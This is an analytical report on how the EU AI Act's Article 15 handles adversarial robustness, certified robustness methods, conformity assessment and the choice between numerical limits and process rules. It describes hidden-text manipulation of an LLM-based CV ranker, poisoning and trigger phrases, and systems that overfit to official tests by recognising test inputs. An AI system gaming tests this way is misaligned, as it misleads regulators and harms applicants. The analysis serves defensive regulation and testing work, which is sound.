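*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies the method to network traffic data. In every test, the share of inputs that withstood attack exceeded the certified accuracy, by up to 30 percentage points. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious confidence bound based on 200 copies. Weak attacks could also explain it, because the researchers designed them against a substitute model. A gap this wide mainly means that the true figure is unknown.

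### The best certified results

A third approach is to design the model to limit how fast its output can change as its input changes. If the output changes by at most K for each unit of change in the input, and the score f(x) is a distance |f(x)| from the decision point, then the decision stays the same within a radius of |f(x)|/K around the input. A simple way to bound K is to multiply the bounds of all the layers, but ten layers with a bound of 2 each give 1,024, which makes the radius too small to be useful. Hu and colleagues avoid this by keeping the bound of every layer at 1.

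The table shows leading results from this approach and from formal verification. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 categories.

| Images | Permitted change | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | Ladner and colleagues |
| Tiny ImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | Ladner and colleagues |
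| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% | Hu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | 63.6% | 55.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |

The ImageNet models have two billion parameters, far more than the verification tools can handle, but they misclassify 43% of unaltered photographs at the smaller radius and 59% at the larger one. The best comparable model from 2025, BRONet, had 52.3% clean and 40.7% certified accuracy at the smaller radius, so most of the recent gain has been in clean accuracy. Randomised smoothing does better on large photographs, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used it in 2022 to certify 71% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5.

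Models with provable resistance are less accurate. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the certified model in the table has a clean accuracy 36 points below that of RobustBench's leader, and its certified accuracy is less than half the leader's accuracy under attack. A provider who switched to the certified model would have a guarantee, but its product would get more than four in ten unaltered images wrong. It would be hard to call that an appropriate level of accuracy under Article 15(1).

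For the models that Ladner and colleagues describe, the proofs narrow robust accuracy to a fairly small range. On the first model in the table, α,β-CROWN proved 66.0% of images robust and ran out of time on 6.6%, so the true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6%. For the second, it is between 35.5% and 36.8%. Some images take very long to decide, though. On one model, the tool left 14% undecided despite having up to 1,000 seconds per image.

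### What a proof would establish for an authority

A sound proof is the best available evidence that a model behaves in a certain way, and its value doesn't depend on how skilled or persistent the tester was. If Article 15 is read as a duty of result, an authority should want this kind of evidence. The authority could ask for the model, the stated change and the test images, and repeat the calculation.

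However, the proof covers only the property that someone chose to check. For most image classifiers, that property is that small changes to the pixels of particular test images don't change the model's answer. Article 15(5) is much broader because it covers any input designed to make the model err.

A *patch*, such as a printed sticker, changes a small area a lot. Suppose it covers 50 by 50 pixels and alters each of their 7,500 colour values by half the scale. The distance is then 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43, which is almost 70 times the radius of 0.64 calculated above, so the certificate does not cover this attack.

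Physical changes are difficult for a different reason, which is that somebody has to describe all their effects on the image mathematically before a tool can check them. When a passenger turns his coat towards the camera, for example, the effects depend on light, folds and distance. Researchers have managed to describe simple movements this way. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 cases in a set of problems about indoor images from a camera that moves or turns slightly. But the movements were on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre, which is probably less than a lift camera shifts every time the doors close.

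For text, the difficulty is defining which sentences count as small variations of each other. The same competition included a set called safeNLP, which covers questions about whether a chatbot is human and requests for medical advice. Its designers reworded each sentence in several ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. They then took the smallest box containing those lists and asked whether a small classifier gives the same answer everywhere inside it. The tools proved 418 cases and refuted 662.

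Neither result transfers directly to real sentences. A new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample inside the box may not match any sentence a person could write. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

The proof offers even less protection against poisoned training data, because it covers only the finished model, not how it was trained. If poisoned data trained the ranking tool to mark down graduates of one university, a verifier might still prove that their low scores are stable. A hidden trigger phrase could also go undetected, since adding it to a CV would normally be a larger change than the proof covers.

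Even for the stated change, certified accuracy is measured only on a set of test images. On a new image, smoothing can show that the answer is stable but not that it is correct. If the lift's detector misses a child and would still miss her after any small change to the image, the certificate for that image is valid but does not make her safer.

Article 15 does not require a mathematical proof. ISO/IEC 24029-2 is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. An authority could hardly fault the maker of a large image classifier for lacking a proof when the models whose robustness can be proved are so inaccurate. But if free tools can check a small model in minutes, a provider who doesn't use them may eventually struggle to show that its testing reflects the generally acknowledged state of the art.

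### Where proofs are practical now

Proofs work best for small networks whose inputs are a modest number of measurements or form fields. With such data, the input changes that a proof covers can also match those an attacker can make, which is rarely true of pixels.

Credit scoring is a high-risk use under Annex III. Suppose a small network uses 20 facts about each applicant, and an applicant could plausibly misstate three of them, such as her rent, by up to 10%. The provider can hold the other 17 constant and use a verifier to check whether any combination of misstatements within that range turns a particular rejection into an approval. A proof that none does would answer a practical question for the lender, but it would not cover an applicant who forges her whole employment history.

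The electricity supply is another candidate, because Annex III covers AI safety components used in running it. One set of competition problems uses networks with up to 680,000 parameters that predict how to operate a power grid. The tools check whether variations in demand could make the prediction violate limits, such as those on the power flowing through a line, by more than a set tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 claims, refuted 6 and left one undecided.

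The problems on aircraft parts are a good model for sensor data in general. They include changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 of the inputs, which is realistic for a few faulty or manipulated sensors. Some also test whether the prediction moves in the right direction when the readings get worse. A provider could use proofs like these for the faults in Article 15(4) as well as for attacks, because the mathematics is the same whatever caused the change.

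When a system has very few inputs, a proof can cover every situation it is designed for, not just the neighbourhood of test examples. The competition includes problems of this kind, on safety certificates for control systems, with two to six inputs and networks of up to about 4,000 parameters. The lift maker could try such a proof for a small network that combines the light barrier, the door's speed and the force on the motor.

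Proving resistance for the lift's camera detector is at the edge of what is possible. In the 2026 competition, tools had to determine whether a simplified version of the object detector YOLO would still find an object after small changes to the image. α,β-CROWN proved that it would in 66 of 72 cases. However, the designers had replaced most of the detector with a much smaller network, and the images were only 52 by 52 pixels. For a full-sized detector, the lift maker would do better to rely on testing with attacks, tests in real lifts and the light barrier.

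## Who checks the evidence, and can a cybersecurity certificate replace it?

Nobody outside the company that made the CV-ranking tool has to look at its test results before it goes on sale, but the lift's obstacle detector normally gets an outside examination. Article 43 of the AI Act creates this difference by setting the conformity assessment procedure for each kind of high-risk system. The difference has little to do with how easy either model is to fool.

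| System | Who assesses it before sale | Does an outsider test the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Most Annex III uses, such as recruitment | The provider | No |
| Biometric systems in Annex III | The provider or a notified body, depending on the standards | Only if a notified body takes part and finds the provider's tests inadequate |
| Annex I products, such as lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | Only if that body finds the provider's tests inadequate |

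### Self-assessment for most listed uses

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of systems under points 2 to 8 of Annex III follow a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, then examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that the development process matches the documentation. The procedure requires no new tests, only a review of the file that results from the testing Article 9 already requires.

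Importers and distributors, further along the supply chain, check even less, and neither has to read a test report. In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, an importer must verify that the provider carried out the assessment and drew up the documentation. A distributor must look for the CE marking, the declaration of conformity and the instructions.

The recitals describe self-assessment as suitable for "an initial phase" because outside certifiers have limited experience with this kind of risk. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to points 2 to 8, but it must first consider how well internal control works and whether there are enough capable notified bodies.

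### How late standards affect biometric systems

Point 1 of Annex III covers remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A provider of such a system may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications (rules the Commission can adopt when suitable standards are missing). It must use a notified body if neither exists, or if it applied a standard only in part. If the Commission cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body examines the restricted part.

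No harmonised standard for Article 15 exists yet. If there is still none in December 2027, and the Commission has adopted no common specifications, every new biometric system will need an outside assessment. A complete set of standards would let providers assess themselves. Under the draft standards, a provider could then choose its own pass mark and judge whether it had met it.

For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

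### Products with their own assessment procedures

The lift maker follows the procedure in lift law, and compliance with Article 15 becomes part of that assessment. The 2026 amendment, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, added periodic audits and an assessment of the provider's quality management system. Notified bodies that already examine lifts may also assess the AI if they meet certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

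Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid assessment by a notified body if it follows harmonised standards. When the product contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. No manufacturer can currently meet that condition.

### What an assessor may demand

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe how the provider tested the system, including the data and metrics it used, and what cybersecurity measures it took. The documentation must also include test logs and reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A signed report would satisfy Annex IV whether 24% of attacks succeeded or 1.5%. But Article 11 also requires the documentation to demonstrate that the system complies, so the provider has to explain why its results are good enough.

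A notified body can check more than the provider's documentation. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data where its task requires this. It may demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

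This order suits most testing, but not adversarial testing. The strongest attacks use the model's gradient, which a tester can't calculate without the parameters. A notified body that starts with black-box attacks and finds nothing may see no reason to ask for more, although the failure of a weak attack is poor evidence of resistance. It could instead specify the settings for a white-box attack and require the provider to run it. It could also argue that black-box tests can never establish how well the model resists an attacker who has a copy of it. That argument seems right, but a provider worried about trade secrets will probably contest it.

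Expertise may be a bigger obstacle than access. A notified body that has inspected lift cables for decades may have no staff who can design an adaptive attack. Notified bodies now apply for designation by type of technology, with separate codes for image-processing systems, generative AI and "emerging" technologies such as AI agents.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment, whoever carried out the original one. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in advance don't count as substantial. The ranking tool's maker could retrain it every month for years without a new assessment if the original documentation described those changes.

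### Certification under the Cybersecurity Act

Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a high-risk system is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it has a certificate or statement of conformity from a scheme under the 2019 Cybersecurity Act. The scheme's reference must have been published in the Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the cybersecurity requirements that the certificate or statement covers, and does not extend to accuracy or robustness to faults.

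A certificate's usefulness as evidence depends on what it covers. Under EUCC, the first scheme the EU adopted, evaluators examine a product against a stated set of security claims. A certificate for the lift's controller might cover encryption and access rights but not whether a patterned coat can fool the camera model. The lift maker would still have to provide evidence about the coat. A statement of conformity may involve no outsider, because the Cybersecurity Act allows schemes in which manufacturers of low-risk products issue it themselves.

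The Commission has proposed replacing the 2019 law. According to JD Supra's *EU Commission Proposes Revised Cybersecurity Act to Bolster EU Cyber Resilience*, certification would stay voluntary, new schemes would have set timelines, and organisations could certify their overall cybersecurity. An organisation's certificate would create a presumption of conformity with some other EU laws. It would fit Article 42(2) badly, because that paragraph concerns certified AI systems, and a well-run company can still sell a model that is easy to fool. The proposal was at its first reading in the European Parliament in June 2026, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Cybersecurity Act 2*.

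### Compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Under its Article 12, which Hannes Snellman's *Art. 12 CRA* reproduces, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if:

- the product has the security properties in Part I of the law's Annex I
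- the manufacturer's processes for handling vulnerabilities comply with Part II
- the declaration of conformity demonstrates that the product achieves the level of protection Article 15 requires

The lift maker must still show separately that its detector works when the lens is dirty, because Article 12 does not change the accuracy and robustness requirements.

A provider can't meet the condition on the declaration with general security processes alone. If the lift maker encrypts its data, manages passwords well and issues prompt updates, but nobody has tried to fool the camera model, it has not demonstrated the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act supports this reading, because it calls for the manufacturer's risk assessment to take account of "data poisoning or adversarial attacks". The provider therefore has to address these attacks under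 either law, but it avoids preparing a second set of documents.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the rule as if compliance with Parts I and II were enough. A provider who relied on that summary could easily leave out the adversarial tests. The firm's omission of the remaining condition is understandable, because the condition is nearly circular. To count as meeting Article 15, the provider must demonstrate the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires. A declaration of conformity is usually only a page or two long, so the demonstration will have to be in the technical documentation behind it.

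The Cyber Resilience Act may be stricter on some points. Manufacturers must sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and the law defines a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker could effectively use it under practical operating conditions. Without this limit, the rule could keep most camera systems off the market, because every large image classifier has adversarial examples that an expert can find in minutes. Changes to single pixels, which no passenger can make, probably don't count. A coat that reliably hides its wearer from the camera might count, unless the light barrier stops the doors anyway.

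The Commission published guidance on the law on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that manufacturers must measure their risks against a regulatory threshold, not their own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures can't reduce a risk enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or purpose. Manufacturers must also review their tests regularly in light of new threats. Repeating an unchanged test, such as trying the same ten manipulated CVs every January, is not enough. The guidance isn't binding, and according to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026) it was still awaiting formal adoption on 1 September.

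### Who can use this route, and when

The ranking tool's maker may not be able to use Article 12. The Cyber Resilience Act covers software that the user downloads, installs or otherwise receives, and any remote processing the product needs to work. Orrick reports that it usually doesn't cover software that runs remotely and that users only access. White text works equally well whether recruiters open the ranking tool in a browser or install it, but the Act probably doesn't apply to the browser version. If they install a program that sends CVs to the maker's own servers, the Act probably covers both the program and the servers.

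In December 2025, before the guidance came out, Taylor Wessing used cloud-based recruitment software as its example of a product that benefits from Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. That example now looks doubtful. The Commission has indicated that it may publish more guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act fits with the AI Act. Medical devices are outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so the maker of breast-screening software can't use Article 12.

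Article 12 applies from 11 December 2027, nine days after the high-risk rules start for Annex III systems. This gap does not affect the lift maker, whose high-risk rules start in August 2028.

The cybersecurity assessment normally follows Article 43 of the AI Act, so a provider who may assess its own AI system may also assess that system's cybersecurity. The exception is "important" and "critical" products that need a stricter procedure under the Cyber Resilience Act. Smart meter gateways, for example, are critical products. If one contained a high-risk AI system that the provider could otherwise assess alone, the stricter procedure would apply to cybersecurity, and the provider would assess everything else itself.

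Under Article 42(3), which copies the Cyber Resilience Act rule into the AI Act, such systems "shall be deemed to comply". Article 42(2) creates only a presumption, which an authority can rebut with evidence that the system is easy to fool. Against a provider relying on Article 42(3), the authority would have to show that one of the conditions was not met. The same evidence would usually be enough, because a system that is easy to fool has not achieved the level of cybersecurity that the declaration must demonstrate.

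### Checklists and method catalogues

With no official test to run, assessors have started to write their own lists. The German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS has published one for Article 15. Four of its items have yes-or-no answers:

- whether the accuracy, error rates and limits are documented
- whether robustness test reports are complete and on record
- whether there is evidence of cybersecurity tests, such as penetration tests and vulnerability scans
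- whether an alert system is in place

A tool that puts every CV containing white text at the top of its ranking could pass all four, as long as its maker had filed the test results. An ordinary vulnerability scan would not detect the weakness either, because it looks for flaws in software, not misleading CVs.

Fraunhofer FOKUS adds six items that need judgement, including whether the testing covers all relevant scenarios and whether the protections are strong and appropriate. These are much closer to what Article 15 requires, but two assessors could easily disagree about them. The yes-or-no items are quick to check, but they only establish whether documents such as a test report exist. That is still useful, because a provider without any test report can hardly demonstrate compliance.

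Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, offer a more systematic catalogue of checks. They separate controls, which concern processes and documents, from tests, which measure how a system behaves. They also sort checks by whether they target the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product. An assessor can therefore see if a provider has supplied plenty of evidence about its processes but none about its model.

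For technical robustness, the catalogue contains five tests and two controls. But to test resistance to attacks, an assessor examines whether "adversarial testing is conducted", which can be answered from the provider's records. The checks for stress testing and fault injection are worded similarly. Only one of the seven checks targets the model. It concerns calibration, meaning whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, and it is the only one of the five tests that clearly depends on a measured result.

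Small changes in wording would make such a catalogue more demanding. These questions are invented.

| Was there a test? | What did the test find? |
|---|---|
| Did the provider carry out adversarial testing? | How many of the 3,000 manipulated CVs reached the top 5? |
| Is there a penetration test report? | Could the testers change a ranking, and has the provider fixed the flaw? |
| Does the system have an alert function? | How long did it take to detect a fall in accuracy from 94% to 88%? |

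The answers in the right-hand column still need a pass mark, but an assessor can compare them with the level stated in the instructions for use.

### Joining a test to a process record

Test results and process records are often useless without each other. An assurance case, the structured argument that Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues recommend, connects them. Suppose the ranking tool's maker claims that, in the version employers now use, hidden text lifts a CV into the top 5 in at most one case in a thousand. That claim depends on four smaller claims.

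| Smaller claim | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text rarely works on version 4.2. | None of 3,000 manipulated CVs reached the top 5. | Test |
| Employers are using version 4.2. | The release log identifies the installed files. | Process record |
| The language model has not changed since the test. | The developer must announce updates, and the maker logs them. | Process record |
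| The test included the tricks that applicants use. | Staff reviewed the list of attacks last month against recruiters' complaints. | Process record |

Suppose the maker ran the test on 10 February and the developer updated the language model on 3 March. The test report is genuine and the log is complete, so both would pass a checklist. But the log shows that the maker tested a different model from the one employers are using. The test therefore no longer supports the main claim, and the maker has to repeat it.

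An assurance case depends on its evidence, so an assessor should check a sample of it. If manipulated CVs succeeded 1% of the time, running 300 new ones through the current version would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. This test could show in an afternoon that a claimed rate of one in a thousand was badly wrong, though it could not confirm the claim.

### When the file is in order and the system fails

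Market surveillance authorities can gather their own evidence instead of relying on the provider's file. Under the EU's general market surveillance law, inspectors can acquire a product under a false identity, examine it and reverse-engineer it. For example, they could pose as an employer, advertise an invented vacancy and upload manipulated CVs. The AI Act also gives them access to the documentation and the data sets. They can demand the source code only if they need it to assess compliance, and if tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have proved insufficient.

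If an authority has sufficient reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 79 requires it to evaluate whether the system complies. Suppose a hidden-text attack succeeds in one case in ten, and the authority concludes that the tool falls below the appropriate level. It must order the provider to correct, withdraw or recall the tool within 15 working days at most. If the provider does nothing, the authority can ban the tool from its national market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. A complete file is no defence, but the authority must take the provider's technical and organisational measures into account when it sets the fine.

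If the provider objects that it followed a harmonised standard, the authority has to rebut the presumption of conformity. Its own test results would be good evidence for this. If it then notifies other countries of a restriction, Article 79 requires it to indicate whether the problem comes from shortcomings in the standards themselves.

Article 82 covers a system that complies with the whole Act and still presents a risk. For example, applicants might discover a trick that nobody in the field knew about when the tool went on sale. The authority can't treat this as a violation of Article 15, but it must require the provider to remove the risk without undue delay. It can therefore protect applicants without first settling whether Article 15 is a duty of result or effort, although that question matters for the fine.

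Since the 2026 amendment, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. If a large AI developer sold a ranking tool built on its own model, a national authority that suspected a violation would have to ask the AI Office to act. The Office would have up to four months to say whether it will. It can bring in outside experts, order the developer to give it access to the system, and impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

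All of these powers depend on someone noticing the failure. An applicant who loses an interview to a cheat will rarely find out, and the cheat has no reason to complain. The employer is better placed to notice. If it has reason to think that normal use of the tool presents a risk, it must suspend the tool and inform the provider and the authority. A national equality body can ask the authority to organise a technical test when it can't tell from the documents whether the tool discriminates.

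## Should the law fix numerical robustness levels or rely on the provider's process?

The AI Act sets no maximum success rate for attacks, so if an inspector's hidden-text attack on the CV-ranking tool succeeds in one case in ten, the authority still has to argue that this is too often. The legislators could have written a maximum into the Act, told the standards bodies to set one, or required only planning, testing and record-keeping, whatever the results. Regulators of food, chemicals and pollution have faced the same choice for decades, and their experience helps to predict how each option would work for AI.

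### When each kind of rule works

A performance-based rule sets a goal and lets firms decide how to reach it. *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces the idea at least to the Code of Hammurabi, which did not specify how thick a house's walls had to be but allowed a builder to be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner.

Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) classifies rules by the stage of a firm's work they regulate. Performance-based rules regulate the results, technology-based rules regulate the equipment or methods, and management-based rules regulate the planning. Management-based rules are therefore process requirements. The following invented rules show how each kind might apply to the ranking tool.

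| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Performance-based | Hidden text must not lift a CV into the top 5 in more than one case in a thousand. |
| Technology-based | The tool must compare the text in each file with the text visible on the page. |
| Management-based | The provider must look for ways to manipulate CVs, choose defences and check that they work. |

In this theory, the right choice depends on how cheaply the government can measure the result, whether the firms are similar, and whether their technology is stable.

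| | Firms alike, technology stable | Firms different or technology changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Result cheap to measure** | Performance or technology rule | Performance rule |
| **Result costly to measure** | Technology rule | Management rule |

Management-based rules are mainly for cases where the other two kinds won't work. They rely on the firm's knowledge of its own risks, which is usually better than an official's. But the firm may have little reason to use that knowledge for the public's benefit, so the government still has to check that the firm's plans are good and that it carries them out.

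Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, apply this theory to AI. They argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed rules, which they call guardrails. They prefer management-based rules, or leashes, which require a company to monitor its system constantly. They classify the AI Act's high-risk rules largely as a leash because Article 9 requires continuous risk management. The leash label fits Article 9 better than Article 15, which also requires a result.

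In a footnote, they accept performance tests for AI with a narrow, well-defined task. A car's AI-assisted brakes, for example, should pass the same test as any other brakes. This exception is broad, because many high-risk systems under the EU's rules do one job, such as watching a lift door or ranking CVs. The argument against uniform tests is strongest for general-purpose models.

### Is robustness cheap to measure?

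Some parts of robustness are cheap to measure and others are not.

| What the authority wants to know | Cheap to measure? | Are the products alike? | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the lift doors stop when the camera fails? | Yes | Mostly | Performance |
| Does plain hidden text fool a ranking tool? | Yes | Mostly | Performance or technology |
| Does a cancer classifier work equally well at every hospital? | No | No | Management |
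| Can an expert who knows the defences fool the system? | No | No | Management |

A script can submit 3,000 manipulated CVs overnight, and anyone can count how many reach the top 5. Measuring a cancer classifier's sensitivity at a new hospital can take years, because there are too few confirmed cancers. An expert attack can take weeks, and if it fails, a better expert might still succeed.

The law doesn't have to use one kind of rule for all of Article 15. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a regulatory problem often has several parts and that a regulator can apply their two tests to each part separately.

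Even when measurement is easy, the test measures a substitute for the real harm, because nobody can count the qualified applicants who lost an interview to a cheat. Coglianese and Lazer accept substitutes that closely track the real outcome. The success rate of white text is a good substitute only until cheats switch to another method.

### The case for numerical levels

A fixed limit makes products comparable. If every ranking tool is tested the same way, an employer can see which one is hardest to fool. An authority with two specialists can enforce the limit, because it only has to show that the measured rate is too high. A provider can't meet the limit by improving its documentation. The provider also knows when it has done enough to comply, and a rival can't undercut it by choosing a laxer threshold.

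One objection to fixed numerical levels is that providers will optimise for the test. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem *specification overfitting*, where developers improve a system's score on one measure, such as robustness, but make the system worse at its main task or on another measure. In the extreme case, a model that always gives the same answer withstands every attack but is useless. A less obvious example would be a filter that recognises the official test CVs by their formatting and lets any other manipulated CV through.

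Roth and colleagues examined 74 highly cited AI papers from 2018 to mid-2023 that measured a property such as robustness or fairness. In 62 of them, researchers also tried to improve the property, and 16 of those 62 contained no analysis that could have revealed specification overfitting. This doesn't show that overfitting occurred in those 16, and the other 46 included at least some check. But a company that must pass a test before selling its product has a stronger incentive to overfit than a researcher does, and less reason to publish the evidence.

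Roth and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on two doubtful assumptions: that every requirement has an accurate metric, and that changing a system to pass a test won't harm its overall performance. The second criticism is a little harsh, since Article 9(4) requires providers to balance the Act's requirements against each other. Still, a standard that set a limit only for robustness would encourage providers to neglect everything else.

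Overfitting is a reason to design the test carefully rather than to abandon numerical levels. Testers can keep the test CVs secret and replace them regularly. They can also set limits for several measures, so that a tool fails if it rejects too many honest CVs, however few cheats get through.

Every attempt at the test must also count under the rules. Suppose the limit is 1% and a tool's true failure rate is 2%. If the test allows at most 3 successful attacks out of 300, the tool has a 15% chance of passing by luck. If the provider can take the test five times with fresh CVs and report only the best result, that chance rises to about 55%.

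Another objection is that numerical limits go out of date. The best score on RobustBench's main test has risen by about 30 points since 2018, so a legal minimum that was demanding then would now admit models far behind the best. A minimum could also have been impossible to meet honestly if regulators had based it on one of the published defences that later failed.

Legislators can reduce this problem by leaving the numbers to standards, which are easier to revise than statutes, though European standards are slow too. They can also set limits only for attacks that change slowly. White text works much the same way from year to year, so a limit on it would stay useful longer than a limit on the latest attacks against language models.

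The third objection, that contexts differ, rules out a single number for all high-risk AI. A ranking tool would be very good if hidden text fooled it only once in a thousand attempts. But suppose 150 people a day are still in a hospital lift's doorway when the doors start to close. A detector that misses one person in a thousand would miss about one a week, so the lift would need another safeguard. Separate limits for lifts and ranking tools would avoid this problem, but someone would have to write them.

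### The case for process

A good process can respond to attacks that nobody had thought of when the rules were written. When applicants switch from white text to an ordinary-looking career summary, a limit on white text does nothing to stop them. A provider that has to review new attacks must deal with the new trick as soon as it learns of it, probably from recruiters' complaints and long before any standards committee does.

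Coglianese and Crum illustrate this with a fatal accident in Arizona in 2018. A self-driving test car detected a woman crossing the road in the dark 5.6 seconds before the crash, but failed to recognize her as a person. They suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have recommended more testing at night. A fixed test might also have exposed the problem, but only if its designers had included pedestrians at night.

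The main objection to process rules is that a provider can complete all the required paperwork and still have a fragile model. Food safety offers some of the best evidence on this. In the late 1990s, the United States introduced a management-based system called HACCP (Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points) for meat, poultry and fish. Each firm had to identify hazards, find the points in production where it could control them, set its own limit for each point, monitor whether it stayed within those limits and keep records. AI providers who set their own thresholds under Article 9 are in a similar position.

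Compliance was poor. Coglianese and Lazer report that the US Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, just under 1% of the plants it inspects. It found significant violations at 44 of them, and 42 had an incomplete hazard analysis. Three years after the rules for fish took effect, most processors' plans still did not comply.

Yet food became safer. The share of meat contaminated with Salmonella fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. Illnesses from seven major types of bacteria fell by 23% between 1996 and 2001. These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. Later research that Coglianese and Crum cite also links food safety plans to fewer illnesses and pollution prevention plans to lower toxic emissions.

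The department combined the plans with official limits for Salmonella and E. coli, so the meat results don't show that plans alone are enough. The limits alone weren't enough either, because the department could test only a few samples and some meat had to be shipped before the laboratory results arrived. The limits made it harder for a plant with a good plan on paper to sell dirty meat, and the plans also applied to meat that wasn't sampled.

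A federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the Salmonella limits exceeded the department's powers, partly because they measured bacteria that were already on the meat when it reached the plant. The maker of a ranking tool might similarly complain that the weakness came with the language model it bought. That argument wouldn't help under the AI Act, because the provider is responsible for the whole system.

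The American inspectors also struggled to judge the plans. Officials in two large inspection offices estimated they would need up to five more years to review them all. Inspectors visited fish processors only once a year, and in about half the cases the production line they had chosen wasn't running, so they could only read the paperwork. Notified bodies and market surveillance authorities could easily face the same problems with AI systems.

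Process rules rely on firms to report what they know, including flaws that may embarrass them. If the maker of the ranking tool discovers that one odd phrase sends any CV to the top, it could leave the flaw out of the risk file instead of fixing it, and an inspector is unlikely to guess the phrase. Coglianese and Lazer warn that firms can most easily conceal the hazards that only they can find. Outside auditors help, but an auditor the firm chooses and pays has some reason to be lenient.

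It is harder to tell whether certified management systems improve security, because nobody can sample attacks the way inspectors sample meat. A company with better monitoring may even report more attacks because it notices more of them. Comparing certified and uncertified companies can also mislead, since companies that already take security seriously are more likely to seek a certificate. Food safety is therefore useful but indirect evidence for what EN 18286, the new quality management standard, might achieve.

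### What companies do now

A rule that relies on the provider's risk assessment works only if the provider recognises the risks. Surveys suggest that many companies using or developing AI do not recognise them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), based on interviews with 28 organisations, reports that practitioners lacked the tools to protect machine-learning systems or detect and respond to attacks.

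*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 82% reported knowledge of machine learning but only 28.7% reported knowledge of its security. Twenty-four (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but only five described something that Grosse and colleagues could classify as an attack on machine learning.

In one of those five cases, which closely resembles the ranking tool, users "spam to optimize their strategy for job search". In another, workers who labelled training data feared that automation would replace them and delayed or sabotaged the work. Two more concerned self-driving vehicles and may have been accidents. A survey can't show whether attacks are rare or companies seldom notice them.

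Companies had more security measures if they had already seen their AI circumvented, expected an attack or had used machine learning for longer. Company size made no significant difference. If experience of attacks prompts companies to act, a legal duty to test in advance could make them act sooner.

Grosse and colleagues also asked practitioners why they considered certain attacks irrelevant. The most common reason for dismissing inputs designed to fool a model was that attackers couldn't access the data (11 replies), followed by how the model was used (10) and doubts about attackers' motives (7). These can be good reasons, but none would excuse the ranking tool's maker, since anyone can upload a CV and most applicants want the job. Five replies confused the data a model receives in use with the data it learned from. An assessor who only checks that the file contains a reason would miss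 such mistakes.

The sample probably overstates awareness. The researchers recruited partly through online communities for machine-learning practitioners, and nine people looked at the questionnaire but declined, saying they knew too little or the topic wasn't relevant to them.

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found that professionals with a security background were more concerned about such attacks, while a machine learning background made no significant difference. They surveyed only 12 people, so this is weak evidence, but the result is plausible. It suggests that a team of only model builders could write an honest risk assessment that leaves out attackers.

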